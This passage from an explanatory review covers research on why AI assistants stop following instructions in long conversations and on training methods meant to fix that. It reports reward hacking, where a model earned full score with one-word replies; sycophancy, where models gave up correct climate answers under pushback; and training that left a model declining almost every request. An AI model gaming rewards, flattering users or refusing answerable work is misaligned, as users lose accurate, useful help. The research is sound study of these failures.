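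To test whether length caused the pollution, the team took 96 of the polluted replies and regenerated them after replacing the earlier assistant text with unrelated text of equal length. The judge found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies. This is good evidence that the content of the earlier replies matters, but it is weaker than it looks. Removing the earlier replies also removed the errors that could carry over, so the judge was unlikely to find pollution. And because the team chose replies that had gone wrong, some would probably have improved on any second attempt. A tester who repeats the experiment should also regenerate replies from the unchanged history, and grade whether the new replies are good.

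In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for earlier "unrelated garbage text" that it had not written. Models can evidently treat inserted replies as their own, which is useful to testers who need to insert them.

### Continuing a pattern

An earlier reply can do harm even if it has no factual errors, by showing the assistant behaving in a way the user has ruled out. Camassa and Shiller measured this by giving an instruction in the first user message and then inserting between 1 and 50 assistant replies that all did something else. They then asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or continued the pattern.

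Some instructions required a fixed phrase, such as answering "USA" to every question when the planted replies answered "EU". Others required a full answer, such as a translation into Russian when the planted replies were in French, or a casual style when the planted replies were formal. The table shows how often some of the 13 models obeyed, averaged over 12 different counts of planted replies. The last two rows show results from the same test with reasoning turned on.

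| Model | Fixed phrase | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes 4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |

This is the best evidence that a model's apparent past behaviour can override an explicit instruction, because the researchers controlled what the earlier replies contained. More planted replies also put more text between the instruction and the question, so the decline over 50 turns combines the effect of the pattern with the effect of distance. But distance can't explain the early failures, which appeared after only three short planted replies. At that point, with a fixed phrase, only six of the 13 models still obeyed more than half the time.

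A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it kept following the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, still gave the instructed phrase 95% of the time after 50 planted replies, and Camassa and Shiller can't explain why.

Models seem to follow instructions better when their replies vary. In a follow-up with three models, they did about as badly when sorting questions into "science" or "humanities" as when repeating a fixed phrase, even though sorting required them to understand each question. When they wrote a few sentences of random facts on a set topic, whatever the question, they did at least as well as on the other full-answer tasks. The researchers suspect that identical short replies trigger a mechanism that copies repeated text, but they didn't examine the models' internals to test this.

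The content of the instruction also affected whether some models obeyed it. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 87% of the time when the fixed phrase was true or favoured helpfulness ("The earth is round", "I love being helpful") and 6% of the time when it was false or opposed helpfulness. A tester who tries only instructions that suit the model's training could therefore badly overestimate how well the model resists a pattern.

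Hermes's written reasoning shows two ways it failed to follow instructions. In one run, after 43 planted translations into French, the model wrote that the user had asked for Russian but that the request must have been a mistake. In another, it wrote that the earlier "EU" replies were errors and that it would answer "USA" from then on, but it still answered "EU". Listing the active instructions would reveal the misunderstanding in the first run but not the failure to act in the second.

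The newsletter resembles the full-answer tasks because each piece has different text, even if the layout repeats. The pressure on the assistant would also be weaker, because its earlier replies mostly obeyed the ban. By the same logic, a run of compliant replies should help an assistant keep complying, as may have happened in ComplexIF.

### Deferring to the latest message

*IHEval* points out that developers typically train models to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes a request. This becomes a fault when the latest message doesn't change the request. Suppose the gardener responds to a 140-word notice with "That's over 150 words, isn't it?" The assistant should count the words and tell her it isn't, but a deferential one would apologise and cut the notice.

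Recent evidence of such deference comes from a test of AI models on factual questions about climate science, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026. The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). In one experiment, the researchers objected to correct answers from 15 models, using three kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a claim to be an expert, and invented evidence (Illingworth, 2026, *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*). All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points (EconoTimes, 2026, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*).

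The published results don't show how each of the 15 models did, so Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of them changed its answer at the first objection in any of the 27 conversations. Claude and Gemini kept saying the false claims were false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, in four of them after being told the user was a climate scientist. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the average for 15 models may be a poor predictor of how any one product behaves.

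These tests are interventions because they change the conversation by adding an objection. Some answers would change anyway, so to measure the objection's effect, a tester should also ask some questions again without objecting. It's less certain how far the result applies to instructions. A model that gives way on a fact about climate science is wrong, because the gardener has no authority over the facts. But she can change her own word limit whenever she likes, so a model that gives way on it may have correctly understood that she wants something new.

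The tester can check for deference in the newsletter conversation by rewording the latest message. For example, the tester can replace "List the jobs for Sunday" with "Which jobs need doing on Sunday?", which requests the same content without hinting at a layout. If the bullets disappear, the model was giving the hint more weight than the ban.

### Fading attention to the system prompt

In a language model, attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the usual design, the attention weights add up to 1, so each new message can reduce the system prompt's share. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed that this explains why assistants drift from a role. According to a summary of that work in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), models strayed significantly from a persona in the system prompt within a few turns, as attention to the prompt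 declined. Li's team called this decline "attention decay".

The idea is plausible, but attention and compliance falling together doesn't show that one causes the other. Attention to any fixed piece of text tends to fall as a conversation grows, even when the model keeps its role. Later results also suggest that fading attention is at most part of the explanation. Models in ComplexIF followed rules from the opening message as well as they followed recent ones, and in *IHEval* a contradictory turn did far more harm than a non-contradictory one.

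A direct test would raise the model's attention to the system prompt while leaving the text unchanged, but even a success would need careful interpretation. *Who is In Charge?* describes a related experiment in which researchers tried to make models favour the system prompt over the user by steering them, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal activations. Compliance rose, but with whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and adding random numbers raised it too. An internal change can therefore improve obedience without repairing the suspected cause, so such experiments need a random change as a control.

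A tester who can't see inside the model can't isolate attention as the cause. If the assistant follows the instruction less often after neutral turns, attention could explain the drop, but so could other effects of conversation length.

### A shift in the assistant's character

Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, examined the activations of three open models for signs that an assistant's whole character shifts. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. They call the resulting direction in activation space the assistant axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving as it usually does.

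They tracked this position through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It stayed in the normal range when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message strongly predicted the next reply's position, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, so the shift didn't simply build up with time. That content explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one.

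Replies further from the usual character were more often followed by harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. To test whether the shift itself was responsible, the team limited it with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. The formula raises any position below the threshold τ to τ and leaves other positions unchanged. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recordings and applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

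Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training. Scores on four tests of ability, including IFEval, didn't fall. When the team replayed several conversations in which a model had gone badly wrong, for example by encouraging a user's delusions, the capped model responded more sensibly.

This intervention shows that the shift contributes to harmful behaviour, but not that it makes a model stop following a word limit or a ban on bullet points. The experiments didn't measure how long the models kept following standing instructions, and IFEval, where scores didn't change, tests single prompts. The newsletter is also the sort of writing task in which the models stayed close to their usual character. The shift is a more likely cause when an assistant that should stay calm and careful changes its manner with a distressed user. If a company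 wants an unusual character, such as the playful strategist Pixel, a cap might work against the system prompt.

Other internal signals may warn of a failure without revealing its cause. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded a model's internal state after each user message and measured whether it kept moving in the same direction from turn to turn. In conversations that failed, the state reversed direction more sharply on average. The differences were small, between 0.03 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the correlation doesn't show that the reversals caused the failures.

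The team then used these signals to decide when the model should reason before acting. Its success rate on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, and it used 11.2% fewer tokens. The signals are therefore useful for choosing when to reason, but the improvement doesn't show that the reversals caused the failures, because extra reasoning can fix many kinds of mistake.

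## Training on varied wordings and kinds of instruction

If an assistant breaks a rule even when everything is in one prompt, a developer who can retrain the model may be able to fix the weakness. The newsletter tool might keep to "under 150 words" but exceed the limit when the gardener writes "150 words is the ceiling". The usual remedy is to train on more wordings. If the tool follows both wordings but never produces a proper table, it needs training on more kinds of instruction.

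### Adding paraphrases to the examples

The simplest method is to take an existing set of supervised fine-tuning examples, reword each instruction, and pair the new wording with the same reply. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried this on four open models, using language models to reword the instructions for 700 tasks. They gave the trained models 56 new tasks, each worded ten ways, and had GPT-4 judge whether pairs of replies agreed. The table shows the percentage of pairs that did.

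| Model | Before training | One wording per task | Ten wordings per task | Ten wordings, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 81.0 |

The total number of examples was the same with one wording as with ten, so the gain between those two columns comes from variety, but it is less than three points for three of the four models. With 20 or 30 wordings per task, the fixed total left too few examples of each task, and agreement fell.

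For the last column, each trained model answered the training tasks in all their wordings, graded its own answers against the correct one, and learned to prefer those it had graded as correct. This stage rewards correctness, which also makes answers agree across wordings because many of the tasks have only one right answer. The same gain in agreement is less likely for tasks with many right answers, such as writing a thank-you note.

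Sadrieh ran a larger comparison, training four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others. Training on a mix of several human-written wordings of each task raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points out of 100, compared with using only the first wording. But scores still depended heavily on the wording used in testing. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the mix, averaged 62.3 with the best wording for each dataset and 30.9 with the worst.

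Dong and colleagues looked for training data that would raise reliable@10, the IFEval++ score that requires a model to pass all ten variants of a prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored about 35%. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, slightly lowered the score. Training on new variants of IFEval's own prompts, paired with replies from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks, raised it above 45% after 200 steps. The team removed training prompts that exactly matched test prompts, but both sets descend from the same 541 originals, so some training prompts may differ from test prompts by only a few words. The experiment shows that targeted practice works on similar prompts, but it is weak evidence about constraints that IFEval lacks.

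A developer can also train the model to do the rewording itself. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase, and check that the same option was right for both before answering. On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%, and the average standard deviation of its accuracy across three wordings of a question fell from about 22 percentage points to 16. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation fell from 26 points to 20, but accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%.

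Even the improvement in consistency is probably overstated. Choi built the test from questions on which this same Llama model had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent. Two models that Choi had not used to choose the questions improved less on general knowledge, and one of them, Mistral 7B, became slightly less consistent on mathematics.

### Penalising differences between wordings

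Adding paraphrases teaches the model the right reply to each wording separately. A consistency penalty also trains it to treat the wordings alike. The developer runs the model on a reference wording and on a paraphrase. At each position in the reply, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. It then adds that difference to the usual loss. One version is:

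loss = −Σₜ ln qₜ(yₜ) + λ Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

Here pₜ and qₜ are the model's probabilities at position t under the reference wording and the paraphrase, yₜ is the correct token, and v runs over all possible tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the reference wording is "no bullet points" and the paraphrase is "keep it in prose". The assistant is about to start a new line, and for simplicity it can choose only an ordinary word or a bullet. The word has probability 0.95 and the bullet 0.05 under the reference wording, but 0.60 and 0.40 under the paraphrase. The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95 ÷ 0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.33. With λ at 0.8, the penalty adds 0.27 to the loss. If training moves the paraphrase's probabilities to 0.90 and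 0.10, the divergence drops to about 0.02.

If the model used bullets under both wordings, the penalty would be zero. Only the first term of the loss, which favours the correct reply, pushes the model away from being consistently wrong.

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) developed an early version of this penalty after finding how much models relied on familiar wording. They collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students and found that accuracy usually fell when these replaced wordings the models had been trained on. In one experiment, models did better on average with a familiar wording of an instruction for the wrong task than with a new wording of the right instruction.

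To fix this, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained a short prefix of artificial tokens that software places before every prompt. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model's score on new wordings rose from 42.9 to 46.6 on one group of tasks and from 39.7 to 41.8 on another. A prefix trained without the penalty changed almost nothing, so the gains came from the penalty. Retraining all the weights on the paraphrases made performance worse, with or without the penalty, and Flan-T5-3B, the other model tested, lost more than eight points on the first group of tasks. The paraphrased set covered only about 1,000 examples, so the model may have lost some of what it had learned from a much larger collection.

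Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the idea to irrelevant cues instead of paraphrases. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give an example of the kind of prompt pair involved. One prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and the other adds that the user thinks it is 14. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that same answer, y, more likely after each prompt x that contains a cue:

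loss = −Σₓ ln P(y | x)

The model supplies its own targets, so nobody has to write good replies, and the developer can generate fresh targets whenever the model changes. DeepMind's researchers compared this training on outputs with a version that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, but matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

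A developer could use the same method for wording, by using the model's reply to "under 150 words" as the training target for "150 words is the ceiling". The result can only be as good as the reply used as the target. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can make existing misbehaviour worse.

Consistency training may also teach the model to ignore differences that matter. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) raises this concern in its title. For example, "150 words is the floor" differs from the gardener's instruction by one word and means the opposite. The instruction-tuned models that Fierro and colleagues studied were already poor at detecting negation, so a test of consistency training should include pairs like this, where the reply should change.

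The penalty may also help only on tasks similar to those in training. When Sadrieh tested a similar penalty on Llama 3.2 1B, it reduced the average divergence between wordings on familiar tasks to 0.024, compared with 0.032 for simply mixing the wordings. On new tasks the figures were 0.088 and 0.084, so the penalty no longer helped. The results also varied by model. The penalty made Llama 3.1 8B the steadiest of ten versions of that model, each trained by a different method, but it made Qwen3 0.6B the least steady, worse even than training on a single wording. Sadrieh tuned the penalty's weight on only one model, and better tuning might help the others.

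Sadrieh's own method combines the changes that each wording makes to the model's weights. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on several wordings of the same examples, for 57% of the weights at least two wordings caused changes in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging partly cancelled these changes. For each weight, Sadrieh's method picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. On the two small models, this roughly halved how much the score for a given question varied across wordings. It gave no such advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights.

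The gap between the best and worst wordings barely narrowed. In a sample of six questions that had been especially sensitive to wording, the retrained model answered four the same way every time, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### Rewarding replies that pass a program's check

Paraphrases don't help much if the assistant can't follow an instruction in any wording. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it needs no example replies, only a way to score the model's own attempts, and a program can do the scoring when the constraints are verifiable. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the training program scores each reply against the others:

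advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight replies meet the gardener's word limit and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training pushes the model toward the successful replies. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The training set therefore needs constraints that the model meets only some of the time.

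Goldstein and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench. A reply received a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and a reward near 0 otherwise. They also trained a copy of the model on LIFT-Train, their own set of document-writing tasks, in which most of the reward depends on content. The table shows the scores out of 100 after 180 steps.

| Test | Before training | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
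|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

IFBench's constraint types don't appear in IFTrain, so the 16-point gain shows that training can carry over to unfamiliar constraints. However, a program can still check IFBench's constraints without evaluating the content. IFTrain produced no gain on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which use written criteria, and the changes on those two tests are small enough to be due to chance for both training sets.

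The training also damaged the replies. On practice prompts that the team had set aside, the median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390, while the reward reached its maximum. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model replied "China" and received the full score. By step 390, 38% of its replies had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

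This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model could exploit the gardener's checkable rules in the same way, because a one-word newsletter piece is under 150 words and has no bullet points. IFEval and IFBench don't check content either, so some of the gains in the table may come from replies no user would want.

IFBench's developers also saw quality fall, according to Goldstein and colleagues, so they used a separate model to score general quality and raised or lowered the reward for replies that met the constraints based on that score. The IFTrain run in the table had no such correction, so it probably shows a larger drop in quality than a careful developer would see. The correction is imperfect, because a well-written reply can score highly for quality without doing the task.

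### Rewarding replies that meet written criteria

LIFT-Train avoids one-word replies by including content in the criteria. An LLM judge checks whether each section covers what the prompt asked for, and a document with the right format but no substance gets very little reward. During this training, the median reply stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring reply had fewer than 30 words. LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in the form of its prompts as well as its reward, so the team also trained on a version without outlines, closer to IFTrain's style. Replies didn't collapse there either, which supports the view that the content criteria prevented the collapse.

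In the experiments, training on one kind of instruction also helped with another, though less than training on both. The team trained Qwen3-32B on constraints tied to sections, on constraints covering a whole document, or on both. Training only on section constraints raised its score on whole-document tasks from 60.4 to 80.5, while training on both kinds raised it to 89.6. Training only on whole-document constraints raised its score on section tasks from 69.1 to 79.8, compared with 91.9 for both. Training on the other kind alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from training on both for whole-document tasks, and about half for section tasks. Arranging the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

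A developer who wants tables, word limits and a warm tone should therefore train on all three. The order probably matters little.

When a judge scores replies against written criteria, its mistakes also affect the reward. In the labelled sample described earlier, the judge in *LIFT* accepted 97% of good replies and 58% of bad ones. If the model wrote four good replies and four bad ones, such a judge would accept an average of about 3.9 good replies and 2.3 bad ones, so more than a third of the rewarded replies would be bad.

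Random mistakes by the judge would mostly slow training down, but repeated mistakes are worse because the model can learn them. If the judge accepts any note that opens with "Dear friends" as warm, training will favour that opening even if the rest of the note is cold. LIFT's own test uses the same judge as the training reward, so some of the rise from 42.3 to 82.2 could reflect habits that the judge wrongly rewards. The other tests in the table can't show whether this happened, because a model that had really learned to write structured documents, but nothing else, might also gain little on them.

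Zhao and colleagues found that preference training with a weak judge can make a model worse. In their preference stage, Vicuna-13B graded its own replies by whether they were the expected type of answer and whether they were correct. The score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 41.3 to 42.8 when the already fine-tuned model was the judge, but fell to 39.6 when the original Vicuna was. Both judges were given the correct answer to compare against, which isn't possible when judging tone.

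Better criteria and judges may reduce the problem. AdvancedIF rewarded models for meeting criteria written by experts and reported gains on other instruction-following tests, but its training data hasn't been released, so other teams can't easily check the result. Whatever the reward, the developer should use a different judge in the final test than in training and have people read a sample of the highest-scoring replies. Tracking reply length during training takes almost no effort and would have revealed the collapse under IFTrain.

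### Whether the training carries over

Much of the gain from varied wordings may be limited to the tasks a model was trained on. Sadrieh also tested the four models on unseen questions from their training tasks, in wordings that the mixture had included. On these questions, mixing wordings raised the average score by 2.3 to 12.4 points over training on the first wording alone, compared with 1.4 to 4.1 points on the new tasks. The new tasks used wordings that no model had been trained on, so the mixture lost part of its advantage. The gain was smaller on new tasks for all four models, though the sizes are hard to compare exactly because the two sets contain different kinds of task.

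For the newsletter tool, it is safest to assume that training has fixed only what the developer has tested. New wordings of familiar rules are too easy a test, so the developer should keep at least one whole kind of instruction out of training, such as conditional rules like the one about the treasurer's email address, and compare the model's performance on it before and after training. If the score rises and people still find the pieces worth printing, the model has probably learned something that applies beyond the training exercises.

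## Training on whole conversations

A model trained only on single requests can learn to follow a word limit however it is worded and still exceed it at turn 20, because it has had no practice at keeping an instruction as a conversation continues. In many of the methods that supply this practice, the developer gives the model some help, such as a reminder of the instruction or the complete request in one prompt, then trains it to reply the same way without the help.

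### Ghost Attention

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example called Ghost Attention. Meta's first Llama 2 chat models tended to forget an instruction such as "Act as Napoleon" after a few turns. To fix this, the developers took existing conversations and attached an instruction to every user message as a reminder. They then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model to give the same final reply as it had with the reminders. The training loss ignored the earlier assistant messages because they might not fit the instruction.

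The training instructions combined hobbies, languages and public figures to imitate. In a human evaluation, people set a persona or hobby in the first message and asked about it later. Without Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it answered correctly every time up to turn 20.

This result is weaker than it looks, because a question like "What is your favorite hobby?" tests whether the model remembers an instruction, not whether its other replies follow it. The model had also trained on the same subjects, hobbies and public figures. For new kinds of instruction, such as always answering in haiku, *Llama 2* gives only examples. The training data also had no conversations in which the instruction changed, though the developers suggested adding some. Without them, a model might learn to keep to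 the gardener's 150-word limit long after she has raised it.

### Why rewarding each reply isn't enough

Ghost Attention suits instructions that the user states in full at the start. It doesn't teach a model what to do when the user hasn't said enough, and neither does ordinary preference training, which scores one reply at a time.

Suppose the gardener asks for a work-day notice without saying where to meet. The assistant can invent a place or ask her. A judge who sees only that exchange might score the finished notice 0.8 and the question 0.4. If guessing leads to a usable final notice half the time and asking does so 85% of the time, asking is better, but training on the judge's scores will still favour guessing. The invented place may be in every draft by turn 5. Training on single exchanges also gives the model little practice at revising, because few of the examples contain an earlier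 reply to correct.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied complete code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. A reward for solving the task gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the researchers simulated the next few turns.

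### Using the complete request as an anchor

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover when its earlier replies were bad. Their method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors, uses the gap between a model's results on complete and sharded requests.

The team made two kinds of conversation from 800 school mathematics problems. One kind is a sharded request. In the other, the user states the whole problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. The team kept only the conversations in which the model did worse than on the complete request. This left 500 conversations for each Qwen model and 600 for Llama.

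For each conversation, the model writes eight versions of the last reply. A program checks whether each answer is correct. The original model, before this training, then reads the complete request in one prompt, and the software calculates how probable that model finds each of the eight replies:

anchor score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

reward = correctness + anchor score ÷ 8

Here pᵢ is the probability of the reply's i-th token, given the complete request and the tokens before it, and correctness is 1 or 0. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an anchor score of about 0.71, which adds 0.09 to its reward. The reward is at least 1 for a correct reply and at most 0.125 for a wrong one, so the anchor can't raise a wrong reply above a correct one. The anchor is most useful when all eight replies are wrong, because it still favours those closer to what the model would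 have written with everything in one prompt.

The table shows each model's average score on three tests: mathematics in pieces, programming in pieces, and mathematics with corrected values.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 54.0 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7 | 58.1 | 69.3 | 42.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 43.9 | 48.9 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
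| Reward for a correct last reply (GRPO) | 52.0 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| The same reward plus the anchor | 57.2 | 67.6 | 78.4 | 49.8 |

Anchors gave every model its best average score, but rewarding correct answers alone produced 60% to 88% of the gain. The training carried over to programming unevenly, raising Qwen3 4B's score from 37.0 to 55.2 but Qwen2.5 7B's only from 31.2 to 35.0. Scores on complete mathematics problems barely changed.

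In one example, a user wants the cost of 12 two-hour physiotherapy sessions and gives the price, $125 an hour, in the last message. An earlier reply had invented an insurance policy that covers 80% of the bill. The untrained model applied this coverage and answered $600, while the trained model ignored it and answered $3,000. More generally, the trained model's last reply still resembled the one before it when the conversation had been going well, but resembled it much less when the earlier replies were misleading.

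Anchors might also help with tasks that no program can check, such as writing a warm notice. When Chen and colleagues removed the correctness reward and kept the anchor, the results were about as good. But they had still used correct answers to choose the training conversations. Without that selection, scores were lower, about level with GRPO on the same data. The anchor can't fix a fault that the model shows even when it gets all the instructions in a single prompt. If the model puts bullets in the gardener's notice in that case, the anchor will reward bullets.

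### Rewarding the outcome of a conversation

Anchors train only the last reply, so they don't teach the model to ask a good question at turn 1. To do that, Wu and colleagues score each reply by what happens next. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, software simulates a few possible continuations of the conversation, and the reply's reward is the average of their scores:

conversation score = task success − length penalty + judge's rating

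The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. The judge rates how engaging and interactive the conversation is. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and computation.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, programming and mathematics. Training raised the share of mathematics problems it solved in conversation from 11.0% to 16.5%, or 11 more of the 200 problems. The original model solved 12.5% when a prompt told it to ask questions. In programming, training raised the figure from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model. Both gains from training are modest. Interactivity in the writing task rose far more, from 46 to 92 out of 100, but the training rewarded interactivity directly.

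Training a model to ask clarifying questions can make it ask too many. On a separate test of questions about a text, the original model asked for clarification on 16% of ambiguous questions and the trained one on 53%. But the share of clear questions answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. If an unnecessary request for clarification is as bad as a missed one, the training helps overall only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. The gardener's requests are mostly clear, so she might find the trained assistant more tiresome than the original.

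Asking also helps little when the user was going to supply the details anyway. Chen and colleagues tested the *CollabLLM* model on sharded requests, where it scored 43.3 on mathematics, compared with 44.3 for the untrained model and 65.4 for one trained with anchors. The anchor-trained model was trained for this sort of conversation, so its higher score doesn't show that it would do better with a user who leaves something out.

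### Rewarding the model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, reward a model for abstaining when the user hasn't yet given it enough information to answer. In most of their training conversations, the user eventually supplies every piece of the request, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The rest stop early, and the model gets a reward of 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

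The model rarely succeeds in long conversations at first, so training starts with complete requests and moves on to requests split into two pieces. It adds another piece each time the model's average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete requests, up to five pieces.

After this training, Qwen3 8B kept 75.1% of its single-prompt score when requests came in pieces, up from 62.6%. It held back from answering in 73.4% of conversations that lacked necessary information, up from 33.5%. The training used only mathematics and programming, but the model's score on database queries also rose, from 46.1 to 63.2. When the model was instead trained to imitate replies from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it kept 62.7% of its single-prompt score, almost the same as before training.

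The proportion of conversations that reward holding back matters a great deal. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Training conversations that reward holding back | Share of single-prompt score kept | Holds back when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
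| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When training rewarded only correct final answers, the model held back from answering less often than before training, even though it practised on whole conversations. An outcome reward can therefore encourage guessing if it gives no credit for waiting. But rewarding abstention in half of the conversations produced a model that declined almost everything, including requests it could have answered. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because declining is much easier to learn than solving the problem.

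The gardener needs to hear that the notice lacks a meeting place, but this reward doesn't require the model to say anything more than "Abstain." Waiting also doesn't help with corrections. If she first says Saturday and later changes it to Sunday, the assistant was right to write the notice after her first message, which seemed complete, and now has to revise it.

For Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods performed about equally well overall. Chen and colleagues calculate that models kept 76.4% of their single-prompt score with the abstention reward and 74.4% with anchors. Anchors did better on mathematics and on commands to other software, while the abstention reward did better on database queries and on programming, which its training had included. Telling the anchor-trained model in its system prompt to abstain when unsure raised the share it kept to 77.3%, so the two methods may work well together.

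### Giving credit to the right turn

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which reply earned it. Suppose an assistant drafting a notice invents a meeting place at turn 1, the user corrects it at turn 4, and the final notice is perfect. Rewarding the whole conversation makes the invention more likely next time. A sensible question at turn 2 also loses credit if the assistant makes an arithmetic mistake at turn 5. Simulating what follows each reply and starting with short conversations both reduce this problem, but neither provides the reply the model should have written at turn 1.

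*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each turn its own training target. The model replies in an ordinary sharded conversation, while a slowly updated copy of it gets a cleaner version. For a reply in the middle, the copy gets the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's. For the last reply, it gets all the user's messages plus the complete request. Training moves the model's token probabilities toward the copy's. The copy doesn't get the complete request at middle turns because that could train the model to use facts the user hasn't given yet.

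The method needs no correct answers or judge. The table compares it with other training methods on Qwen2.5 7B, with results averaged over mathematics, programming, database queries and commands to other software.

| Training | Complete request | Sharded request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5 | 53.0 |
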